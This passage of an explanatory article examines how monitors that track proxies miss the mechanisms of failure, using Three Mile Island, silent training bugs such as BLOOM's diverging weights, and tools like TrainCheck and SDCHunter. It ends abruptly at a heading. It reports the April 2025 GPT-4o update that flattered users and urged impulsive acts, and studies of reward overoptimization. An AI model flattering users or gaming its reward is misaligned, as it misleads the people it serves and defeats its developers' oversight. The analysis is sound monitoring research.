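# Proxy monitors that observe outputs but miss the mechanism of failure in AI systems

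## Monitors, proxies and the phases of a failure

A monitor is any procedure that takes readings from a system, before or during use, to detect failure. Most monitors measure a proxy, which is an easier-to-observe substitute for the quantity that matters. AI developers track error rates, test scores, user ratings and the text their models produce, but a system can fail while all of these stay normal. Nuclear engineers encountered the same problem decades earlier when monitoring a valve.

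At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 reactor in Pennsylvania stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, so the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam. The indicator light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

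A second proxy made things worse. The plant had no instrument for the water level over the reactor core, because in normal operation the vessel around the core is always full. The staff relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure, and that level was high. They feared the tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. Without enough water to cover it, the core overheated and partly melted.

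The mechanism of a failure is the causal process that leads from a fault to harm. At Three Mile Island it was the loss of water, and the command signal was the indicator furthest from it. Valve position is closer, and an item in the NRC's *Task II.D*, part of the action plan that followed the accident, called on plants to show the position of their relief and safety valves in the control room. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) evaluated sensors that are closer still. They work like microphones, picking up the noise of steam rushing through the valve from the outside of the valve or the nearby pipe. That noise is far louder than the background when the valve is tightly shut.

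### Four phases, with a shop as the example

A failure passes through four phases, and a monitor can observe it in any of them. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer questions about returns. The shop has recently cut its return period from 60 days to 30. An employee takes example conversations for training the model from an old folder, and all of them give the return period as 60 days.

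| Phase | What happens at the shop | A reading that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The old conversations go into the training file | A comparison of the file with the current policy |
| Internal state | Training changes the model until "60" is the answer it computes as most probable | The probabilities the model computes for "30" and "60" |
| Behaviour | The assistant promises customers 60 days | A comparison of its answers with the policy |
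| Harm | Customers return goods on day 45 and the shop refuses to pay | Complaints and refused refunds |

The shop takes none of these readings while the assistant is in use. It measures the share of conversations that end without a request for a human employee. A customer who is wrongly told "60 days" leaves just as satisfied as one who hears the right answer, perhaps more so, and the wrong answer therefore doesn't lower the share.

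Early readings are more useful because the shop can still do more about the problem. The employee can repair the training file in an hour, before anyone outside the shop has lost anything. Once the assistant has given wrong answers, the shop can still write to the customers who received them. Once the shop has refused their refunds, it can only compensate them. But early readings are also harder to interpret. Training files are full of stale or odd lines that never affect an answer, and a shop that stopped work over each of them would release nothing. A refused refund leaves little room for doubt. The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the first alarm that someone acts on. At the shop it could easily be six weeks, since no customer has a reason to complain before day 31.

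### How developers train, test and serve a language model

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out close to random, so the first predictions are useless. At each training step, the training program runs the model on a stretch of real text and measures the loss, which is how far the predictions missed. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times. Throughout training, engineers watch the loss curve, a plot of the loss over these steps, which should fall.

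This first stage yields a model that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, often called fine-tuning. They may show it examples of good answers, as the shop did. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the program adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward often comes from a second model that developers have trained to predict which answers people prefer. This reward is already a proxy, and training directly optimizes the assistant to increase it.

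Developers test a model during training and again afterward. The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Companies also ask people to try the model, and they may give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results with the old version's.

Serving means running the finished model for its users. Copies of the weights sit on many machines, and software directs each request to one of them. The machine computes the next token's probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The intermediate numbers it computes are the model's activations, which users never see. Some models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. Others act as agents: they run programs, open files or use websites over many steps with little supervision. Operators monitor the service with the same measurements they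 use for any website, such as response times and the share of requests that return an error.

None of these checks detects the shop's mistake. The loss falls because the model is learning its examples well. The test questions come from the same outdated folder, so "60 days" scores as correct. The servers deliver the wrong answer quickly and without technical errors.

### The condition for a blind spot

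The shop's history could have gone two ways. In one, the employee picks the right folder, and the training file, the test and the assistant all give 30 days. In the other, the employee picks the wrong folder, and all three give 60. In both, the loss falls in the same way, the test score is 98%, nine in ten conversations end without a call for a human, and the servers return an error for two requests in a thousand. An alarm based only on these four readings would therefore fire in both histories or in neither. Stricter thresholds or a more attentive operator would not help, because the shop needs a reading that differs between the two histories.

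That is a blind spot, a failure during which every deployed monitor gives readings it would also give in normal operation. Real readings fluctuate, so "the same" has to mean the same within their usual variation. A fault that spoils one conversation in a thousand may hide in the noise for a week and then stand out in a month's data. (Control engineers have a formal test of whether a fault can be diagnosed from a given set of readings, which belongs with the design of monitors.)

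Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, a preprint of August 2026, gives the condition a notation. Let s be the state of the system and let M be the set of monitors in place, M₁ to Mₙ. Her detectability predicate δ takes one of two values:

- δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one monitor in M gives a reading outside its normal range in state s;
- δ(s, M) = 0 if every reading falls inside its normal range.

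δ is 0 for the failing shop with its four monitors. Adding a fifth monitor that compares a sample of answers with the policy page raises δ to 1.

The predicate does not account for how people respond to a reading. According to the NRC, alarms were ringing and warning lights flashing at Three Mile Island, so δ was 1 and the accident was not strictly a blind spot. Yet the operators did not realise that they were losing coolant, even though much besides the valve's indicator light was abnormal. The detection delay therefore runs to the first alarm that someone acts on.

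With the same notation Bajaj separates two kinds of blind spot. Let M* stand for every measurement that someone could make from the signals the system offers, whether or not anyone makes it. A blind spot is incidental if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1, so that an available signal would show the failure and nobody reads it. It is structural if δ(s, M*) = 0 as well. An incidental blind spot calls for installing a known monitor, a structural one for a new kind of measurement. Her examples are these:

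| Kind | Failure | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | A model's answers contain personal data, and nobody has set up a filter for them | A simple pattern search over the answers |
| Structural | A reinforcement learning program uses a wrong ratio in its calculations | A comparison of the code with an outside specification |

The wrong ratio comes from TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself. By Bajaj's account, calculating that penalty requires a ratio for each token, which is the probability the current model gives the token divided by the probability the reference version gives it. Under one of the library's settings, the code instead used the average ratio over the whole answer. If three tokens have ratios of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, the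 average is 1.0, so the program treats all three as though their probabilities had not changed. The loss fell, rewards rose and benchmark scores were plausible. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a specification from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The blind spot in this example is probably not structural. The program had the ratio of every token, since it averaged them, and Bajaj's summary of the case lists an audit of those ratios as one way to find the bug. The training run lacked the correct formula to check them against. If that formula counts as an available signal, the blind spot is incidental. The label depends on what M* includes, so an author who calls a blind spot structural should list its contents. In the shop's case, the kind of failure depends on which records the shop keeps. If it deletes all conversations for privacy and keeps only counts, no analysis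 of the counts will reveal the wrong answer, but an employee can find it quickly by reading if the shop saves fifty conversations a week.

### How often monitors miss a failure

Counts of such failures are few and rough. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press, and labelled 19 of them, or 53%, as silent. By this she means that people discovered the failure only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. (Her data set also holds 14 composite incidents, which she leaves out of this figure.)

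The figure is weak evidence for any general rate. Bajaj, an independent researcher, chose and labelled the incidents herself. A second annotator, an engineer at Meta whose work the preprint cites, agreed with her on the class of failure in all 20 incidents he checked, but he did not check whether they were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are evaluation failures, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that class, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection is also not limited to AI, since it includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which involved no machine learning and whose false shortfalls led to the prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters.

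The label is used inconsistently. The preprint opens with the New York lawyer who filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented, and presents this as a model example of a failure that no monitor registered. Yet the data set lists the same incident as "delayed", with discovery after 48 hours. A public record can also contain only failures that someone eventually noticed.

A much larger study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), covers hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. A report by a person is a looser criterion than Bajaj's silence, because an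 engineer may notice a fault within minutes, so the 38.3% should not be averaged with Bajaj's figure or ranked against it. The comparison between Microsoft's services is more useful because it holds the company and its record-keeping constant.

Part of the gap may close as the services mature. Chen and colleagues point out that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other cloud services, which measure things like processor load, response time and throughput. One monitor that they reproduce raises an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It doesn't count a fluent wrong answer as a failed call, and users, rather than monitors, often reported bad output from the models. More sensitive settings would have added to the false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of alarms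 for generative AI, against 3.8% elsewhere.

Tallies like these show little about why a given monitor raised no alert. Explaining that requires cases with a detailed record. The seven below range from training to use: a training run, an update to ChatGPT, faults in the serving of Claude, the written reasoning of language models, standard tests for misaligned tendencies, a hospital's sepsis alarm, and agents at work in 2026. In each case, the proxy failed to track the mechanism for a different reason.

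## A training run with a normal loss curve and diverging weights

In 2022 Hugging Face trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs over three and a half months. For ten days, weights that should have been identical on different GPUs drifted apart while the loss curve looked normal. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the error with help from Stas Bekman, who wrote Hugging Face's account of the training. They also built a tool, TrainCheck, that catches the error almost at once in a small reproduction.

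### How the copies came apart

A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so the engineers divided the work in several ways at once. The important one here is tensor parallelism, which splits a single layer across a group of GPUs. Each GPU holds one slice of the layer's weights, computes its share of the result and exchanges it with the others.

This exchange takes time and isn't worthwhile for small layers. LayerNorm layers, which rescale the activations between the larger layers, hold less than 1% of the model's weights, so every GPU in the group keeps a complete copy of them. The copies stay equal only because they start equal and receive the same update at every step.

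The bug that made the updates unequal was in the gradient-clipping code of DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training on many GPUs. Clipping keeps an unusually large gradient from changing the weights too much. When ‖g‖, the overall size of the whole model's gradient g, exceeds a fixed limit c, the program multiplies every part of g by c/‖g‖.

The program goes through the gradients twice to clip them. When it computes their overall size, ‖g‖, it should count each LayerNorm gradient once and skip the duplicates on other GPUs. When it applies the clipping factor, it should include every copy. The slides for Jiang and colleagues' conference talk show that DeepSpeed skipped the duplicates in the second pass too, so only the first GPU in each group clipped its LayerNorm gradients. With a limit of 1 and an overall size of 4, that GPU would shrink a gradient of 0.08 to 0.02, while the other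 GPUs in the group would keep using 0.08.

The loss probably stayed normal because each GPU's slices of the larger layers were training alongside that GPU's own copy of LayerNorm. The mismatched parts could adapt to each other, and the loss measured how well they predicted text together. This causes trouble when engineers merge the slices into a single file, which holds only one copy of each LayerNorm layer. They do this at the end of training, or earlier if they have to rearrange the model across the GPUs, for instance after one breaks down. BLOOM's developers found the divergence by luck while investigating another error. The blind spot was incidental, since the weights were in memory all along and nobody compared them.

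The accounts agree that ten days passed before detection but differ on how long the repair took. The case study in the technical report gives nine more days for merging the weights and limiting the damage. Its introduction gives 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem, and the slides give four to diagnose and fix it. The figures may measure different things, because correcting the code is quicker than repairing the weights. Nine days is the best figure for the repair because it is the only one with a description of the work.

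To see what merging does to a model with this fault, Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model on computer code, with the same bug and four-way tensor parallelism. They measured how much its loss and perplexity changed when they merged the weights. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both.)

| Training steps | Data | Change in loss | Change in perplexity |
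|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Validation | +0.014 (1.14%) | +0.050 (1.43%) |
| 2,000 | Test | +0.032 (2.74%) | +0.107 (3.30%) |
| 4,000 | Validation | +0.033 (3.05%) | +0.099 (3.36%) |
| 4,000 | Test | +0.047 (4.67%) | +0.131 (4.79%) |

The merged model is worse in every row, and the gap on the validation data more than doubles between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. These results support the account of the mechanism, but they can't be used to estimate how much performance BLOOM would have lost, because BLOOM was much larger and the copies drift further apart only at steps where clipping takes effect.

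### How TrainCheck derives its rules

An engineer who suspected this fault could write the check in a few lines, but it is hard to know in advance which of several thousand possible checks to write. TrainCheck derives its checks from training programs that already work, such as the official tutorials of the software libraries. It looks for invariants, which are statements about internal values that must hold whenever the system works correctly.

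The tool first records a trace. It wraps the library's functions so that it can log every call and every change to the model's weights, along with the training step and the GPU's position in its group. Writing out all the weights would take far too long, so the tool logs a hash instead, which is a short number calculated from the weights that is always the same for equal weights.

TrainCheck then fills in a small set of templates with the functions and variables that appear in the log:

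| Template | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two variables have equal values, even as those values change | Copies of a layer on two GPUs |
| EventContain | One event happens during another | The optimizer's step contains a change to the weights |
| APISequence | Certain calls all occur, in a fixed order | The program clears the old gradients before computing new ones |
| APIArg | A call's arguments stay the same, or differ, across all calls | Data loaders start from different random seeds |
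| APIOutput | A call's result meets a condition | A batch comes out with as many items as went in |

Each filled-in template is a hypothesis, and most are wrong. For BLOOM, the tool started with the hypothesis that any two weight tensors (arrays of weights) are equal. In the trace, 38 pairs failed this test for every pair that passed. A tool that kept only the rules that usually hold would have discarded this hypothesis.

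TrainCheck instead looks for a precondition, a description that fits all the passing pairs and none of the failing ones. In the BLOOM example, the passing pair carried a label marking its weights as not split across GPUs. Both tensors were also stored on a GPU, but so were those in the failing pairs, and the tool drops conditions that separate nothing. If no precondition emerges at all, it discards the hypothesis. What remained for BLOOM was this rule, as the slides present it with the names slightly shortened:

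`Consistent(Parameter.data, Parameter.data)`
`when UNEQUAL(TP_RANK) and EQUAL(step) and EQUAL(name) and CONSTANT(tensor_model_parallel, false)`

`TP_RANK` is the GPU's position in its tensor-parallel group. Written as an equation, with wᵢ(n, t) for the weights called n on GPU i after step t, the rule is

wᵢ(n, t) = wⱼ(n, t) for all i ≠ j in the group, at every step t, if n is a layer that the group does not split.

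In the last stage, the tool attaches the chosen rules to a new training run and records only the calls and variables they mention. When a rule's precondition holds but its relation doesn't, the tool raises an alarm and names the rule. In the reproduction of the BLOOM error, clipping first took effect at the second step and the alarm came at the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single value is enough to trigger the alarm. A companion rule compares the copies of the model in data parallelism, where groups of GPUs train the same model on different text. That rule still held, so the engineers knew to look at how the optimizer treats unsplit layers.

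TrainCheck found the rule using a much smaller run than BLOOM's. The example program ran on two GPUs and used a different optimizer.

### Results, cost and misses

Jiang and colleagues first collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, most of them from the public issue pages of software libraries. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. The team searched for reports with words like "silent" and kept the well-documented ones, so these shares describe only errors that somebody solved and wrote up.

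The test used 20 reproduced errors, six from the collection and 14 new ones. TrainCheck caught 18 within one training step of the fault taking effect. Three kinds of detector that monitored loss and accuracy for spikes, plateaus and outliers caught two between them, both in runs where the model had stopped learning altogether. The BLOOM error is among the 18, but it should count for less than the others because it inspired TrainCheck's design.

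The tool also helped find six previously unknown bugs in widely used libraries. Users had already reported problems in these cases, so TrainCheck's main contribution was locating the faults.

In the formal test, TrainCheck's false positive rate stayed below 2% on tutorial programs with no known bugs when the team had derived the rules from five or six other programs. An engineer may still have to sift through many irrelevant reports. In one of the six new cases, where an optimizer held the wrong set of weights, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. More than half of those 48 concerned missing calls to a function that the model doesn't use.

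The technical report gives a typical slowdown of less than 2%, rising to 60% for toy models with very short steps. The slides give a more cautious "under 11%" for realistic settings. Both figures are for 100 rules, chosen from about 3,000 that six programs can yield. The team's servers had at most eight GPUs, so the slowdown on a run like BLOOM's is an extrapolation, though the BLOOM rule alone needs only one reading of the weights per step.

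TrainCheck missed the two faults because both were confined to ordinary numbers or temporary variables inside a function, which it does not track as it does the model and the optimizer. In one case, the program miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped too early. In the other, a function for saving the model assembled a corrupted copy of its weights. Every training step was correct, so neither fault could violate a rule about training steps.

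*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) is a simpler test that runs 18 checks on a single batch of data before training, typically in about a second. Gwardys judged that such a test could catch only three of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's public collection. Most of the others are in compilers, frameworks or the coordination between GPUs, which a test of one model on one batch does not exercise.

### GPUs that miscompute

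Correct code can still produce wrong weights if a GPU calculates wrongly. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service. Some 40% appeared about a year later, which points to wear.

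In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model. In at least six of them the loss spiked, each time at a different step, while other runs went smoothly. A bug in the code would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so after several repetitions the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

The usual remedy is a stress test, in which every GPU performs heavy calculations with known answers. At ByteDance, the best of three such tests found 37.5% of the defective GPUs and the worst found 20%. The faults depend on the operation and its inputs. One GPU made mistakes only in matrix multiplication, only for inputs within certain ranges, and with errors smaller than 0.001. Its temperature, clock speed and memory error counters were all normal, so the hardware's own monitors missed the fault, just as the loss curve does.

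Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, therefore repeats the actual training work. It goes back to the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and replays the steps that led to the alert with the same data. The replay has two phases.

The first phase narrows the search to one group of GPUs. SDCHunter divides the cluster into two halves that each hold complete copies of the model, and gives both the same data. Healthy halves produce bit-for-bit identical results. The system compares hashes of the numbers that pass between stages of the model, which adds less than 4% to the running time. If the results differ and it is unclear which half is right, comparison with a third copy on spare machines identifies the faulty one. In practice, fewer than 100 replayed steps were enough. The engineers then remove the suspect group, and training resumes within an hour.

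The second phase runs offline after the main job has resumed. SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, hashes every intermediate result, and compares the hashes to find the first result that differs. This identifies the operation and the GPU that produced it. The second phase also takes less than an hour. Doing this across the whole cluster would be impractical, since hashing after every operation added 684% to the running time. Heavy instrumentation can also hide the fault. On two defective GPUs it lowered the error rate, apparently because it changed the timing.

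By the time of the paper, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it covers 100% of the confirmed cases, but this figure is close to circular because the confirmed cases appear to be those same 40 GPUs. Every detection rate in their comparison is a multiple of 2.5%, which is one GPU in 40. A defective GPU that SDCHunter never found would not be counted, and the share that stress tests miss is calculated from the same list. The trial with artificial faults is more informative, and SDCHunter found 91% of them.

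SDCHunter also starts only after an alert, usually a crash or a strange loss curve. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a run's tensors by 1% or 10%. The loss at first differed from an untouched run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. So a GPU with small errors could spoil a model for weeks without anyone starting a replay.

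TrainCheck's equality rule would not reliably close this gap. In data parallelism, the GPUs add up their gradients before updating the weights. If one GPU contributes a wrong gradient, the sum is wrong, every copy of the weights receives the same wrong update, and the copies remain equal.

### Where the randomness comes from

Jiang and colleagues argue that checks on training need not be statistical, even though chance affects much of the process, from the initial weights to the order of the data. They claim that the apparent randomness comes from checking at too high a level, and that exact rules become possible below the level of loss and accuracy.

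The evidence from ByteDance supports only part of this. Computers round the results when they add numbers, so the order of the terms matters. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, in whatever order they finish. Zheng and colleagues ran one basic operation repeatedly on the same input and got a spread of results, so there is randomness even in single operations. Changes in the network between the machines also altered the loss, and moving a job from 64 to 128 GPUs altered it more than a defective GPU did.

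The BLOOM rule is exact because it compares copies within one run at the same step. These copies should all receive the same summed gradient, so they should match whatever order the GPUs used for the sum. Two separate runs may sum in different orders, so their values aren't guaranteed to match. Whether to expect an exact match depends less on the level of the check than on whether the two values went through the same rounding.

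Engineers who want to compare separate runs can remove the randomness or allow for it. ByteDance removes it by fixing the random seeds, the order of additions and the order of messages between GPUs, during normal training as well as in replays. This takes considerable engineering, but according to Zheng and colleagues it changes the time per step by less than 0.01%.

### The TRL bug and the choice of a reference

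TTrace, a tool from New York University and Amazon, takes the other route. It tests a program for training on many GPUs by running it beside a trusted version for a single GPU, on a smaller model and before the real training begins. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, give both programs the same starting weights and the same data, let them run for one step, and compare the intermediate results. For a tensor A from the trusted version and its counterpart B, the error is

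error(A, B) = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖.

Some error is normal, because the programs add numbers in different orders. TTrace estimates how much by running the trusted version a second time with its input changed by about the size of one rounding error. The resulting differences set the threshold for each tensor. In the reported examples, the errors in correct programs stayed close to the size of a rounding error, and bugs produced errors around 100 times as large.

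TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the team reproduced from Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and related software. It also found three new bugs, one of which left LayerNorm weights out of sync between GPUs, much as in BLOOM. TTrace detected another bug in 54 seconds, while the loss curve took more than 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, to move 3% away from the correct curve.

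TTrace-style checking would catch the TRL bug, the averaged ratio that Bajaj classes as a structural blind spot, if the trusted version came from a separate implementation of the published specification. The two programs' results would then differ by far more than rounding error wherever the ratios vary within an answer. But if the trusted version were TRL itself on a single GPU, both programs would contain the same wrong formula and their results would match. TrainCheck has the same weakness, since the average would satisfy rules derived from TRL's own runs.

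An independent statement of the right formula can be hard to find. Liger, a library of faster training code, calculated the ratio for each token, which Bajaj calls correct. A proposed change to Liger describes this as a bug because it differs from TRL, and switches to a single ratio for the whole answer. Liger's test had not exposed the difference because the test's reference code also used the ratio for each token. If Bajaj is right, a contributor treated TRL's faulty code as the standard and copied the fault into Liger's correct code. The two accounts also describe different ratios. Bajaj divides by the probability from the fixed reference model, whereas the Liger text appears to divide by the probability from the earlier version of the model that wrote the answer.

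The bug also seems to affect fewer runs than Bajaj suggests. She counts any run that used TRL's sequence-level setting before the fix, but according to the Liger text, a further option must also be switched on, one that corrects the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for the method built around sequence-level ratios sets that penalty to zero, so a mistake in the penalty has no effect there. Bajaj's claim that the curves looked healthy is plausible but undocumented, because her case study contains no loss or reward curves from an affected run.

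### What invariants do not cover

All these tools check whether a program carries out the intended calculation, not whether that calculation was a good choice. An unsuitable loss function, badly prepared data or too high a learning rate can ruin a model without breaking any rule, and Jiang and colleagues leave such design choices out of TrainCheck's scope.

BLOOM's developers also had this sort of problem when training in a 16-bit number format called float16. The loss exploded repeatedly, and they brought it under control by switching to another format, bfloat16, and clipping the gradients. The problem was obvious from the loss curve, but no invariant would have flagged float16, because the program was doing what its developers had asked. The remedy relied on the bfloat16 optimizer and its clipping code, which is where the silent bug was.

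TrainCheck reads only Python code, but much of the arithmetic on a GPU runs in lower-level languages. It also interferes with the compiler that many engineers use to speed up training. Because it stores hashes of tensors, it can show that two tensors differ but not by how much, so it cannot track a value that is slowly growing out of control.

None of this would help the online shop that trained its assistant on an outdated return policy. Even if its training program clipped every gradient correctly and kept every copy of the weights identical, the assistant would still promise customers 60 days to return a purchase.

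## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests and flattered its users

A badly chosen reward can spoil a model, just as outdated examples can. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It had passed the company's tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

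### The release and the checks before it

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

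Before the release, OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly the harm a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage in a small group of users | Users seemed to like the update |
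| Expert testers | How the model behaves in practice, in the testers' own judgment | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made them part of the release process.

The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the vague unease of some testers, who worried mostly about a change in tone and style. No one explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well, and a week later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, and OpenAI does not report how often testers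 had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without that number, it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved.

The testers noticed something slightly abnormal, so the case was not a complete blind spot, but nobody acted on the warning, as with the alarms at Three Mile Island. Detection took about three days from the start of the rollout, and longer counting from the trial.

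### How approval became a reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several weighted reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

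Some invented numbers show how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose a user presents a weak business plan, and the model might give a frank answer or a flattering one:

| | Primary reward | Approval reward | Total with 30% weight on approval | Total with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

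Training makes the frank answer more probable when approval has a weight of 30%, and the flattering answer more probable when the weight is 50%. The ranking flips at about 43%, and an engineer who looked at either reward by itself would see nothing unusual.

The A/B test could not correct this because it counted the same clicks, along with other signs of approval. When a test and a reward use the same measure, a good test result mostly confirms that training raised that measure. BLOOM's loss curve had looked normal despite the failure, but here the failure probably raised the approval scores. A higher minimum for approval would not have stopped the release. An alarm for unusually high approval might have, but it would also have gone off for real improvements.

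OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment" and published no figures to support it. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Some trial users may have liked the update for reasons unrelated to flattery, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removed the thumbs reward and measured sycophancy again.

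### When more reward makes the answers worse

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Three OpenAI researchers had measured this effect in language models well before the incident, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They needed far more human ratings than they could afford, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to imitate its choices. Finally, they optimized a language model against one of these proxies and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

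The proxy reward kept rising as training went on. The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this formula:

R(d) = d (α − β log d), with d = √KL

- R is the average gold reward, compared with that of the model before reinforcement learning, for which R = 0.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the model. To calculate it, one takes answers from the trained model, divides the probability that the trained model gives each answer by the probability that the original model gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios.
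- α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first.
- β determines how strongly further optimization pulls it down.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are illustrative values. At a KL of 64, d is 8 and log 8 is 2.08, so R = 8 × (1 − 0.4 × 2.08) = 1.35. Other distances give these results:

| KL | d | Gold reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
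| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times, whatever the values of α and β. Meanwhile the proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who sees only the proxy sees only that a KL of 225 looks much better than a KL of 4.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different faults of the proxy. Random errors in its scores lower α, because some of the optimization goes into selecting answers that the proxy overrates by chance. The fall in true quality, which β describes, comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in their experiments it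 helped no more than stopping early would have. They warn that this result may depend on the settings.

The formula has held up fairly well in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, it fitted the results, although a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

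√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the KL that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the model further brings no more real gain and risks over-optimization. More data helps slowly: by this rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

These experiments study only the gap between a reward model and the preferences it imitates. The gap that probably mattered most at OpenAI is between the preferences people express and what they actually want, which Gao and colleagues say their set-up does not capture. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from real users, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still reward flattery if users approve of it. Fresh feedback should delay the fall that Gao's formula predicts, but it would not help here if it came from the same ratings.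 The April update therefore illustrates Goodhart's law but is not a measured instance of Gao's curve.

### Do people prefer answers that serve them badly?

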